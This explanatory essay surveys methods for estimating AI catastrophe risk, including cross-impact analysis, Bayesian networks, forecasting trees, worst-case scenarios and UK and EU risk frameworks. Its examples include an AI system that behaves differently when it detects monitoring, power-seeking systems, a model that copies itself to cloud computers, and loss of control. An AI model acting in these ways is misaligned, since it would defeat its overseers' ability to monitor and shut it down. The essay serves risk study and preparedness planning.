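Because the scores are uncertain, analysts can reduce this problem by keeping configurations that fail by a small margin. Weimer-Jehle's book uses thresholds of this kind. Here, a two-point threshold would add the configurations that fail most narrowly (fast, broad and strict; slow, restricted and lax) but still omit the dangerous one, which fails by six points because lax governance scores −3 and strict governance +3. A group concerned with risk would do better to examine the cycle as well as the stable scenarios, and to consider how long each step might last.

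*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that cross-impact analysis without probabilities is problematic for risk assessment, which usually aims for estimates that may overstate the risk but should never understate it. Discarding a possible configuration breaks that rule because any harm it could cause then counts as zero. The paper's alternative keeps the experts' judgements about dependence but expresses them as probabilities.

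## Putting probabilities on combinations

Cross-impact analysis can also use probabilities. Each possible configuration then receives a weight, so analysts do not have to discard any of them, and a brief, dangerous combination stays in the analysis even when other factors make it less likely. However, experts have to supply many numbers, and their answers to different questions can contradict each other.

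### Gordon and Hayward's simulation

The probabilistic version is older and started as a game. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recounts that he and Olaf Helmer designed it in the mid-1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away thousands of copies for its hundredth anniversary. Each card named a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others.

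In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the game into a computer program. Analysts enter a starting probability for each event and a matrix showing how each event changes the others. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the remaining probabilities and moves on until it has decided every event. It repeats this process many times, and the share of runs in which an event happens becomes its revised probability.

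Take two events, fast AI progress with a starting probability of 0.5 and strict governance with 0.4. Suppose the experts intended 0.4 for the case where progress is not fast, and think fast progress would raise it to 0.6. In half the runs, the program draws the outcome for progress first. Governance is then strict with probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is not, or 0.5 on average. In the other half, the program draws governance first, at 0.4, so progress has no effect on it. The revised probability of strict governance is therefore 0.45.

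That figure depends on the random order. If governments always respond to progress, the answer should be 0.5. The same thing seems to happen in Gordon's worked example for the chemical industry. His experts put the probability of declining returns on conventional research at 0.20, rising to 0.40 if government intervened more in innovation. When he made intervention certain and ran the program again, it returned 0.29. All eight results of his two tests lie within 0.01 of the midpoint between the starting probability and the one the experts gave for that case. An analyst who tested an AI treaty this way would probably report about half the effect the experts estimated.

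Most later users ask for starting probabilities that already account for the other events. The 0.4 for strict governance is then an average over cases with and without fast progress. If fast progress has a probability of 0.5, and strict governance has a probability of 0.6 when progress is fast, then strict governance must have a probability of 0.2 when it is not, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The program needs both figures because the absence of fast progress also changes the probability of strict governance.

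Analysts usually apply the changes to odds, meaning the probability divided by one minus the probability. Fast progress raises the odds of strict governance from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. If a serious accident alone would raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, it multiplies the odds by 6. Both together give odds of 0.67 × 2.25 × 6 = 9, or a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the probability of 0.4 by 1.5 and then by 2 would give an impossible 1.2. The odds rule always gives a valid probability, but it assumes that an accident multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not progress is fast, and the experts were not asked whether this is true.

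### Testing answers for coherence

Suppose an expert gives fast progress a probability of 0.5, strict governance a probability of 0.4, and strict governance a probability of 0.6 if progress is fast. These three answers determine how many of 100 equally likely futures fall into each combination of progress and governance.

| | Strict governance | Not strict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30 | 20 | 50 |
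| Not fast | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Progress is fast in 30 of the 40 futures with strict governance, so the probability of fast progress given strict governance must be 0.75. The rule behind this is

P(fast) × P(strict given fast) = P(strict) × P(fast given strict)

because both sides equal the probability that the two hold together. Any answer other than 0.75 contradicts the other three.

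The probability of fast progress given strict governance describes what one should infer about progress on learning that governance turned out strict. If fast progress tends to alarm governments, strict governance is a sign that progress was fast. Many sensible people would instead say something like 0.4 because strict rules slow progress down, but that describes what the rules cause. Gordon's wording, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?", is easy to read causally. In cross-impact balances, progress can promote governance while governance hinders progress, as in the example that never settled. Conditional probabilities can't work this way, because if one state raises the probability of another, learning that the second holds must also raise the probability of the first. An analyst who wants both effects needs separate factors for progress before the rules and progress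 after them.

Gordon describes a weaker test, which checks each answer against limits set by the single probabilities:

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If the formula gives a limit below 0 or above 1, the limit is set to 0 or 1. The limits for fast progress given strict governance are 0 and 1, so the check does not catch the mistaken answer of 0.4. Gordon's example has four events and twelve conditional probabilities. All twelve lie within the limits, but for each of the six pairs of events, the two conditional probabilities give different probabilities that both events happen. For events 1 and 2, one gives 0.125 and the other gives 0.24.

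Running the simulation does not expose the problem either. With the expert's 0.4, the two events happen together in 30 percent of the runs that decide progress first and 16 percent of those that decide governance first, or 23 percent overall. But the revised single probabilities are still exactly 0.5 and 0.4, so an analyst who checked only those would see nothing wrong.

### Repairing the answers

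SMIC, a French method associated with the planner Michel Godet, corrects such answers by calculation. Experts give the probability of each event, both on its own and if another event does or does not happen. A program then searches for probabilities for all the configurations. These must be non-negative and sum to 1, and they are chosen to minimize the sum of squared differences between the pairwise probabilities they imply and the experts' answers.

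If the repair in the two-event case keeps the single probabilities at 0.5 and 0.4, it only has to set the probability that both events happen. The expert's conditional probabilities imply values of 0.30 and 0.16 for it, and their average, 0.23, minimizes the sum of squared differences from the two. The repaired probability of strict governance given fast progress is then 0.46, down from 0.6, and that of fast progress given strict governance is 0.575, up from 0.4. The result is coherent, but it implies a weak positive link that the expert never asserted.

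Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, avoid this particular contradiction by asking for one number per pair of states. This multiplier is the probability of one state given the other, divided by its ordinary probability. In the example it is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the other direction gives the same value, 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. They use a heat alarm and a smoke alarm to show that the multiplier need not describe a cause. Neither alarm sets off the other, but when one is ringing, the other is more likely to be ringing too.

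Other contradictions remain. In Roponen and Salo's example of an island planning its electricity supply, plausible-looking multipliers for nuclear power and renewables produce joint probabilities that sum to 1.014 instead of 1. They then fit the nearest coherent distribution that keeps the single probabilities fixed, and identify the multiplier that fits worst so that the experts can reconsider it. They applied the method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces.

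Checking one pair at a time can also miss contradictions among three events. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and each pair has a 0.05 probability of occurring together. The probabilities for each pair are consistent alone, but the probability that at least one of the three events happens would be at least 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35, which exceeds 1. A search over all configurations would find the contradiction, because no set of probabilities fits the answers.

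The size of the error determines whether to correct it automatically or go back to the experts. A sum of 1.014 is probably a rounding error, which a program can fix. An answer of 0.4 where the expert's other answers require 0.75 shows that the expert understood the question differently or hadn't thought about one direction of the link. Gordon thinks only the participants can decide which judgement to change, and counts what they learn from doing so among the method's main benefits. Correcting the answers automatically would remove that benefit.

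### 511 numbers or 45

The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 possible configurations. A full joint distribution over them needs 511 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. Estimating one probability for each factor and one joint probability for each of the 36 pairs needs only 45 numbers. A group could answer 45 questions in an afternoon, but 511 would be impractical.

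The 45 answers leave 466 numbers undetermined, and in Roponen and Salo's method the software partly determines them. They start the calculation from equal values, which gives results close to a uniform distribution, and they acknowledge that another solver or starting point could produce different probabilities from the same answers. They also show how to find the highest and lowest probability a chosen configuration can have while still matching the fitted pairwise figures. For a dangerous combination, that range is more informative than the single number because it shows how tightly the experts' judgements constrain the probability.

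Simulation can also miss dangerous configurations that are rare. In 1,000 runs, a configuration with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing. Roponen and Salo raise this objection to the early methods, and their own method calculates the probability of every configuration directly.

Analysts who ask separately for the probability of A given B and of B given A need even more estimates, with 90 conditional probabilities for ten events and 1,560 for 40. Gordon writes of the questionnaire, "The chances for falling asleep before completion are high." He also concedes that nobody had shown conditional probabilities to be more accurate than direct estimates. The method assumes that breaking a question into parts helps, but for events without precedent the parts may be as hard to judge as the whole.

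### Networks and trees

A Bayesian network reduces the number of questions by stating which factors directly affect which others. It is a diagram with an arrow to each factor from each factor that directly affects it. The experts give each factor's probability for every combination of its direct influences. The analyst assumes that once those influences are known, earlier factors in the diagram make no further difference. If no factor has more than two arrows leading into it, nine yes-or-no factors need at most 1 + 2 + 7 × 4 = 31 numbers.

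The network needs fewer probabilities because the analyst leaves out some arrows. Suppose fast progress affects both deployment and governance, with no arrow between those two. If progress is fast, deployment is broad with probability 0.7 and governance is strict with probability 0.6. If it is not, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The governance figures are the same as before. The probability of fast progress, broad deployment and governance that is not strict is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14. But broad deployment might cause accidents that lead to strict rules, or give companies the political influence to prevent them. With the same five numbers, the probability could be as low as 0.05 in the first case and as high as 0.20 in the second. Adding the missing arrow raises the number of probabilities needed from five to seven, as many as a full joint distribution of three factors requires.

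Networks also cannot contain loops. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this among the limits of using them for AI. If progress prompts regulation and regulation then slows progress, the network needs a separate copy of each factor for each period, and every copy needs its own probabilities.

Engineers more often use fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. An event tree starts from a triggering event, such as a power cut, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safeguard. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use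 of both to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex system.

Both kinds of tree can represent dependence, but analysts often treat failures as independent so that they can multiply the probabilities. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against a dangerous action, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that in 2 percent of cases a single flaw defeats all three, for example because the system has learned to behave differently when it detects monitoring. The probability that all three fail then rises to about 1 in 50, but testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each can still fail 1 time in 10 overall.

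According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If an attack has five steps, each with a probability of 0.5, its success rate is about 3 percent when the steps are independent. If the same underlying skill decides all five, the rate could be as high as 50 percent. Modeling the dependence between parameters requires many more estimates, since ten parameters have 45 pairs, and the participants warned that these estimates can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

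### Asking for every combination

When there are few enough events, researchers can ask for the whole joint distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a project on AI risk that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, with a follow-up in 2024. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction (a fall in the world's population below 5,000) by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The most promising questions went into longer surveys.

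A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that ends in the outcome of interest. Its arrows need not represent causes. The researchers scored each question by how much learning its answer would change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, on expectation. An event therefore scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate substantially. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

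Seven superforecasters then judged all 16 combinations of four events:

- by 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or freedom of movement
- by 2030, experts conclude that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical and cheap to make
- by 2050, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people, and the response does little to reduce the danger
- by 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has been seeking power

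Each forecaster gave the probability of every combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The form required the 16 combination probabilities to sum to 100 percent and showed the forecaster the overall risk that the answers implied. The answers supplied 15 free numbers for the combinations and 16 for extinction. Together these make the 31 numbers that five yes-or-no events require, so no software had to fill in missing probabilities. The same approach with nine factors would again require the 511 questions.

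The averaged answers implied an overall risk of 0.94 percent. The risk would be 10.7 times higher if all four events happened and about 0.3 times as high if none did. In the main survey of mid-2023, the average had been 0.25 percent. Two people had since raised their estimates, one of them from 1 percent to 4.2 percent, which alone adds nearly half a percentage point to an average of seven estimates. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or the exercise itself, could explain the increase. Working through vivid scenarios can distort probability judgements.

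One person also had a large effect on which questions ranked highest. One superforecaster gave the loss of access to money, elections or housing a probability of 0.5 percent, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The researchers checked that the risk passing through an event did not exceed the total risk. These answers are coherent, since 0.005 × 0.10 is 0.05 percent, half of this person's total. Largely because of this answer, the question ranked first among the superforecasters' questions for 2030. The researchers advise against putting much weight on the rankings because the samples are so small.

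The trees are more useful for showing where two camps disagree. The 11 experts, most of whom were very worried about AI, put the risk of extinction at 16.8 percent on average, 67 times the superforecasters' 0.25 percent. They differed far less about the early event that both groups ranked first for 2030, which the experts gave a 37 percent chance and the superforecasters 16 percent. Even if all four of the bad events happened, the superforecasters' average would rise only to about 10 percent, still below the experts' 16.8 percent. The groups would therefore still have disagreed about extinction even if they had agreed about the next 25 years of warning signs, so their dispute must lie mainly in what they think such signs lead to.

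*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, also by the institute, similarly describes how worried and sceptical participants found different questions informative. Those informative to the worried group tended to be about alignment, while those informative to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. In August 2024 the institute opened the extinction question, four of its indicators and the matching conditional questions to the public on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) accepts forecasts until 2100. The estimates from 2023 and early 2024 are now a historical record because AI systems have improved greatly since. After the first deadlines, in 2030, researchers will be able to check whether people change their minds by as much as they predicted.

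### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees, event trees and failure records to estimate how often a system will fail and how badly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the method transfers poorly to AI. Engineers can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they cannot do the same with a neural network. An AI system may also fail in ways that no one included in the trees. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

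Their framework therefore avoids precise probabilities. Assessors go through a list of a system's features, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example orders of magnitude, record the assumptions behind each estimate, and combine the results in a report card.

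Broad probability bands avoid the false precision of decimals, but they widen quickly when the steps in a chain are multiplied together. If an assessor puts each of three steps between 1 and 10 percent, the probability of the whole chain lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator could use this range to rule out a risk of 1 in 50, but not to decide whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000.

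Jackson and colleagues compare two newer proposals for assessing catastrophic misuse. The first models particular attacks. It estimates how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, first without AI and then with it. Experts use an AI system's scores on hacking benchmarks to estimate how these figures would change, and the researchers have also tried language models in place of the experts. The second proposal uses a Bayesian network to judge whether an AI-enabled cyberattack crosses a threshold that should trigger action, such as delaying a release. Developers of both proposals and Wisakanto herself helped write the report, so it is not an independent assessment.

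It nevertheless acknowledges weaknesses. The catastrophes these models describe have not happened, so nobody can test the overall estimates. Most models also cover only a few chosen scenarios, so their results are best read as lower bounds and are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Using language models as experts is partly circular, because they resemble the systems under assessment. As a more practical step, the workshop suggested testing single parts of a risk model, for example by running trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's figure.

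### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Critics of such numbers can point out that the result of combining them depends on the formula. The ordinary average of 16.8 and 0.25 percent is 8.5 percent, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 2 percent. Neither figure represents what either group believed. Some participants in the risk-modelling workshop similarly worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when their inputs are weak.

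Defenders reply that many decisions do not need an exact number. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 percent, the experts and the superforecasters should both support it, even though their estimates differ 67-fold. If the threshold is 1 percent, their disagreement matters. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different totals and still rank three interventions in the same order, which is often all a decision-maker needs. They recommend keeping several models and treating agreement between them as evidence.

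The argument about rankings depends on the independence assumptions behind it. In the example of three safeguards, a model that assumes independence shows the risk halving when one safeguard's failure rate is halved. It shows no benefit from removing the common flaw, because it leaves the flaw out. When the flaw is included, halving the safeguard's failure rate reduces the risk by about 1 percent, while removing the flaw reduces it by about 97 percent. Several models that all left out the flaw would produce the same wrong ranking. Agreement between models is better evidence when different people drew the diagrams, and so far the same few researchers have written much of this work.

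Separate diagrams also suit disagreements about AI better than a shared one. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's model, but warns that people often disagree because they see the world differently. A worried expert may reason mainly from whether anyone can align a powerful system, and a sceptic from whether AI has yet killed anyone. If both fill in the sceptic's tree, the expert's main reason for concern ends up hidden in the last probability because the tree has no other place for it. Each camp could instead draw its own network and then estimate the numbers in the other's. A 67-fold gap might remain, but readers could see which arrows caused it.

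## Worst-case scenarios

A worst-case scenario is chosen for its severity, sometimes with a minimum probability. Experts whose estimates of a catastrophe's probability differ 67-fold may still agree on what it would look like, and a planner can prepare for it before they agree on how likely it is. Emergency planners, bank supervisors and insurers build such scenarios in different ways, and all of their methods have some bearing on AI policy.

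### Combining the worst states

Combining the worst state of each factor can produce an impossible scenario. Suppose one team of analysts studies concealment and decides that the worst state of deployment is a system that never leaves its laboratory, because outsiders cannot see what it does. Another team studies misuse and decides that the worst state is a system anyone can run. A summary that combines these findings would describe a system that is both confined to its laboratory and available to everyone. A consistency matrix would reveal the contradiction if analysts filled it in before writing the summary.

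The recipe can also produce a scenario that is possible but far from the worst. Suppose an early accident would do 10 units of harm and frighten governments into adopting safeguards that prevent 80 percent of later harm. Without those safeguards, later harm would be 5 units if AI reaches moderate capability and 200 if it reaches very high capability.

| Total harm | Moderate capability | Very high capability |
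|---|---|---|
| No early accident | 5 | 200 |
| Early accident | 11 | 50 |

An analyst who changes one factor at a time from the mildest case, then combines the changes that increase harm, can miss the worst case. If the mildest case causes 5 units of harm, an early accident alone might raise this to 11 and very high capability alone to 200, while the two together cause 50. The worst case is then very high capability with no early accident and no preparation. An early accident increases harm at moderate capability but reduces it at very high capability, so the analyst has to assess the two factors together.

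The analyst therefore has to remove the impossible configurations, estimate the harm in each of the rest and compare the totals. A group could do this by hand for the 20 configurations left in the earlier matrix of progress, deployment and governance. For ten factors with three states each, it would need a program and a rule that assigns harm to every configuration. A mistake in that rule could change which configuration ranks worst, so reviewing the twenty that rank worst would be safer than trusting the top one.

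Requiring worst-case scenarios to meet a minimum probability makes them harder to identify, because a combination of individually plausible states may fall below that minimum. When five factors each have a 1 in 10 chance of being in their worst state, the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000 if the factors are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they are not.

### The reasonable worst case

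The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a government assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It contains 95 risks, including floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks.

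According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, the department that owns a risk sets its worst case and scores it. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the result. Guidance in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) asks owners for a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk, based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Using the same standard for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

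UK officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2 percent, and a 5 means one above 25 percent. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. In 2015 the period was five years for both, according to chapter 3 of the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*.

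The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) uses a similar method for health hazards. Officials draft each scenario before they score its likelihood, and by then they have already discounted extreme versions. An informal judgement of probability therefore decides which versions are formally scored. That judgement can be based on long records for river floods, but for advanced AI it depends largely on who makes it.

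The official guide describes the excluded extremes in words, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the underlying assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, or more than two years away. The guide uses a two-year horizon only for malicious acts. Over five years, 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 0.005 percent, so the lowest likelihood band would cover risks that differ as much as 40-fold in probability.

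A floor can also hide a large share of the expected harm. The figures below are invented.

| Scenario | Harm (units) | Probability over five years | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud with public AI models | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Failure of an AI service that hospitals rely on | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| AI-run cyberattack on several utilities | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| The same attack during a severe winter storm | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
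| Permanent loss of control of a powerful system | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

With a minimum probability of 0.5 percent, the reasonable worst case is the attack on utilities. Loss of control is excluded because it is 50 times less likely than that minimum, yet it accounts for 10 of the 21 units of expected harm. It would meet the much lower minimum that Mengesha and colleagues report, but an assessor who thought it five times less likely would exclude it. AI experts disagree by much more than a factor of five.

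A fixed time horizon can also leave out dangers that take a long time to prepare for. A danger that cannot arise for six years has zero probability in a five-year assessment, even if it is nearly certain afterwards. The omission does no harm if the government can prepare in a year, but if preparation takes eight years, the danger enters the register too late.

### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which officials define as discrete events that call for an emergency response. They class AI as a chronic risk, a continuous challenge that erodes security, the economy or ways of life over years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 chronic risks separately. Departments must still show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones. The 2026 guide's example is AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

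In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss of control. The science department's minister said in another answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that many experts take the possibility seriously, and pointed to research at the government's AI Security Institute. The edition of the register published in July 2026 still classified AI as a chronic risk.

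Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits gradual effects such as growing dependence on a few suppliers, but it fits loss of control poorly, because a system escaping its operators would be a single event that needs an emergency response. The separate register may deal with this well, but the public scales were meant to let officials compare emergencies such as a pandemic and a power cut. Anyone seeking money and attention for an AI emergency left off those scales has to make the case another way.

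### Working backwards from failure

An ordinary stress test of a bank starts from a shock, such as a recession, and calculates the losses. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and asks what could have caused it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended the technique in 2009, after the financial crisis exposed how mild many banks' chosen shocks were. Starting from failure prevents managers from choosing a shock that they already know the bank can survive.

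The two methods solve opposite problems:

reasonable worst case: the greatest harm among scenarios with probability ≥ floor

reverse stress test: the greatest probability among scenarios with harm ≥ threshold

In the invented table, suppose the emergency services can cope with up to 500 units of harm. The most probable scenario beyond that limit is the cyberattack during a winter storm, which the 0.5 percent floor had excluded. The planners can identify it by judging that it is more probable than loss of control, without knowing either probability.

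A reverse stress test for AI might start from a harmful system that no authority can shut down. This could happen only if the operator is unable or unwilling to act and nobody else has both the legal power and the technical access to do so. Planners would then ask how each of these conditions could arise and which could arise together. Fault trees also work backward from an accident, but a reverse stress test doesn't need to list every route to it or give each one a probability.

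The most probable route to a failure may account for only a small part of the risk. If it has a probability of 0.1 percent and thirty other routes have 0.02 percent each, the others together are six times as likely, and a plan that blocks only the leading route would remove one seventh of the risk. The method also depends on someone naming the failure, so it cannot uncover a kind of catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

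### Stories for underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address that gap. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. Their procedure moves events from the last group into the second and then attaches probabilities to them. It has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
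2. Insurance underwriters estimate how probable the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

Each story specifies actors, actions and a sequence of events. Ideally it also includes at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the catastrophe, so that officials can look for ways to intervene. Writers may get carried away by their own plots, so underwriters who didn't write the story estimate how likely it is, and they can call it nearly impossible.

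The mathematics treats catastrophes as events that occur at random, as insurers often do. The expected annual loss from one type of event is its yearly rate multiplied by its average damage. An imagined catastrophe with a rate of 1 in 100 a year and average damage of 50 billion dollars has an expected loss of 500 million dollars a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices only some imagined risks. If the analyst notices one fifth of them, the estimate includes 100 million dollars of the expected loss and misses 400 million. Carpenter and colleagues prove general versions of this result and show that speculation is most valuable in the early rounds, before casual observers catch up.

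These proofs do not show that the underwriters' figures would be right. The model measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, so that estimate counts as correct by definition. When Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the damage estimates, they assume the errors average out to zero. That assumption would fail if the underwriters all overestimated an unfamiliar danger tenfold. Carpenter and colleagues also model catastrophes as independent, although they acknowledge that real ones may cluster and cascade, which is when joint risk is greatest.

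A story detailed enough to include the street corner and the hour has a probability close to zero if the underwriter takes it literally. But if there are 1,000 similar versions with other places and times, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability that one of them happens is about 1 in 1,000. The underwriter therefore needs to know which class of events the story represents, and the agency must make sure that the classes don't overlap, or it will count some dangers twice.

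The closest precedent is an annual exercise under the American terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002. The Treasury describes an attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and insurers estimate their losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an AI version. It reports that the Treasury has run the exercise 11 times, that at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and that the programme costs 4 to 7 million dollars a year. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider.

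The exercise shows that a government can get hundreds of insurers to estimate the cost of an event that has never happened. It tests only half of the procedure, because insurers mainly estimate the cost of the attack, not its probability. The essay argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but insurers can do this only if someone asks them for probabilities. Neither publication reports a trial with AI scenarios. The 2025 paper suggests trying the idea as the best way to find out whether it is useless.

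Forecasters could supply some of the missing numbers. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) collected estimates for several kinds of harm, and many of the estimates were conditional on a specified scenario of AI progress. These estimates show how much more dangerous the respondents think rapid progress would be, but they cover broad outcomes, not the detailed stories Carpenter and colleagues have in mind.

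Publishing the scenarios may also create risks. Malicious people could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the described actions and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for others to check and improve them.

### European rules and emergency plans

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits developers who sign it to writing scenarios of how each serious risk they identify could come about. They then use the scenarios to model the risk and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words. The chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary,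 but it gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

The code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. It sets no common severity or minimum likelihood, so one developer could describe a mild cyberattack and another a national emergency, and both would comply. The British rule exists to prevent that kind of mismatch. The code also lets the same company write and score its scenarios, whereas Carpenter and colleagues would separate the two tasks, though the code does provide for outside evaluation of models in many cases. Because the scenarios are organised by risk, a developer could probably complete all four sets without considering what would happen if two of the risks occurred at once.

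Governments have published less about what they would do in an emergency. In October 2025, RAND outlined how to plan responses to loss of control, and other researchers have examined how the American government would detect and handle AI threats. Carpenter's 2026 essay quotes RAND's conclusion from exercises on loss of control that governments "lack a common framework to analyse and respond" to the danger.

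Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to derive such plans from severe scenarios. They consider loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each class of risk, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is tangible or whether AI has begun to improve itself, and look for one scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. If several fit, they take the most severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but their full table has 28. The method is a search in the sense described above because it requires someone to look for a severe case in combinations that a group might otherwise skip.

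Planners can use worst-case scenarios to identify what a government would need in order to respond. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can work out who would detect this, which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. They can answer these questions without estimating how likely the event is.

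The team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the results as illustrative. It judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government would need all 12 together. If it had a 90 percent chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, it would have all 12 only 28 percent of the time. The researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking existing relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps are inexpensive, and their value doesn't depend much on the exact ratings.

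A set of worst-case scenarios can focus too heavily on the most recent shock. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American officials used for national emergency planning in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the officials drew up.

### Planning for influenza

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) described reasonable worst cases for human diseases. In the influenza scenario in that decade's registers, half the population fell ill and there were as many as 750,000 additional deaths. The entry for new infectious diseases was far milder, with several thousand people expected to have symptoms and up to 100 deaths in the 2017 edition.

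COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far more than planners had allowed for from a new disease but far fewer than in their worst case for influenza. People without symptoms spread COVID-19, and Mengesha and colleagues say the failure to anticipate this made the response ineffective. In 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

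Officials had fixed one factor, the type of pathogen, and made the others severe. Their worst case for influenza became the plan for pandemics in general. A search across features such as how a disease spreads, when symptoms appear and whether drugs exist would at least have included a severe disease that people can spread while they have no symptoms.

Planning for influenza still helped, because stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for staff absences are useful in any pandemic. The mistake was to treat one severe scenario as if it covered the others. A government that prepared only for an AI system escaping from a laboratory could be similarly unprepared if millions of legitimate copies failed together.

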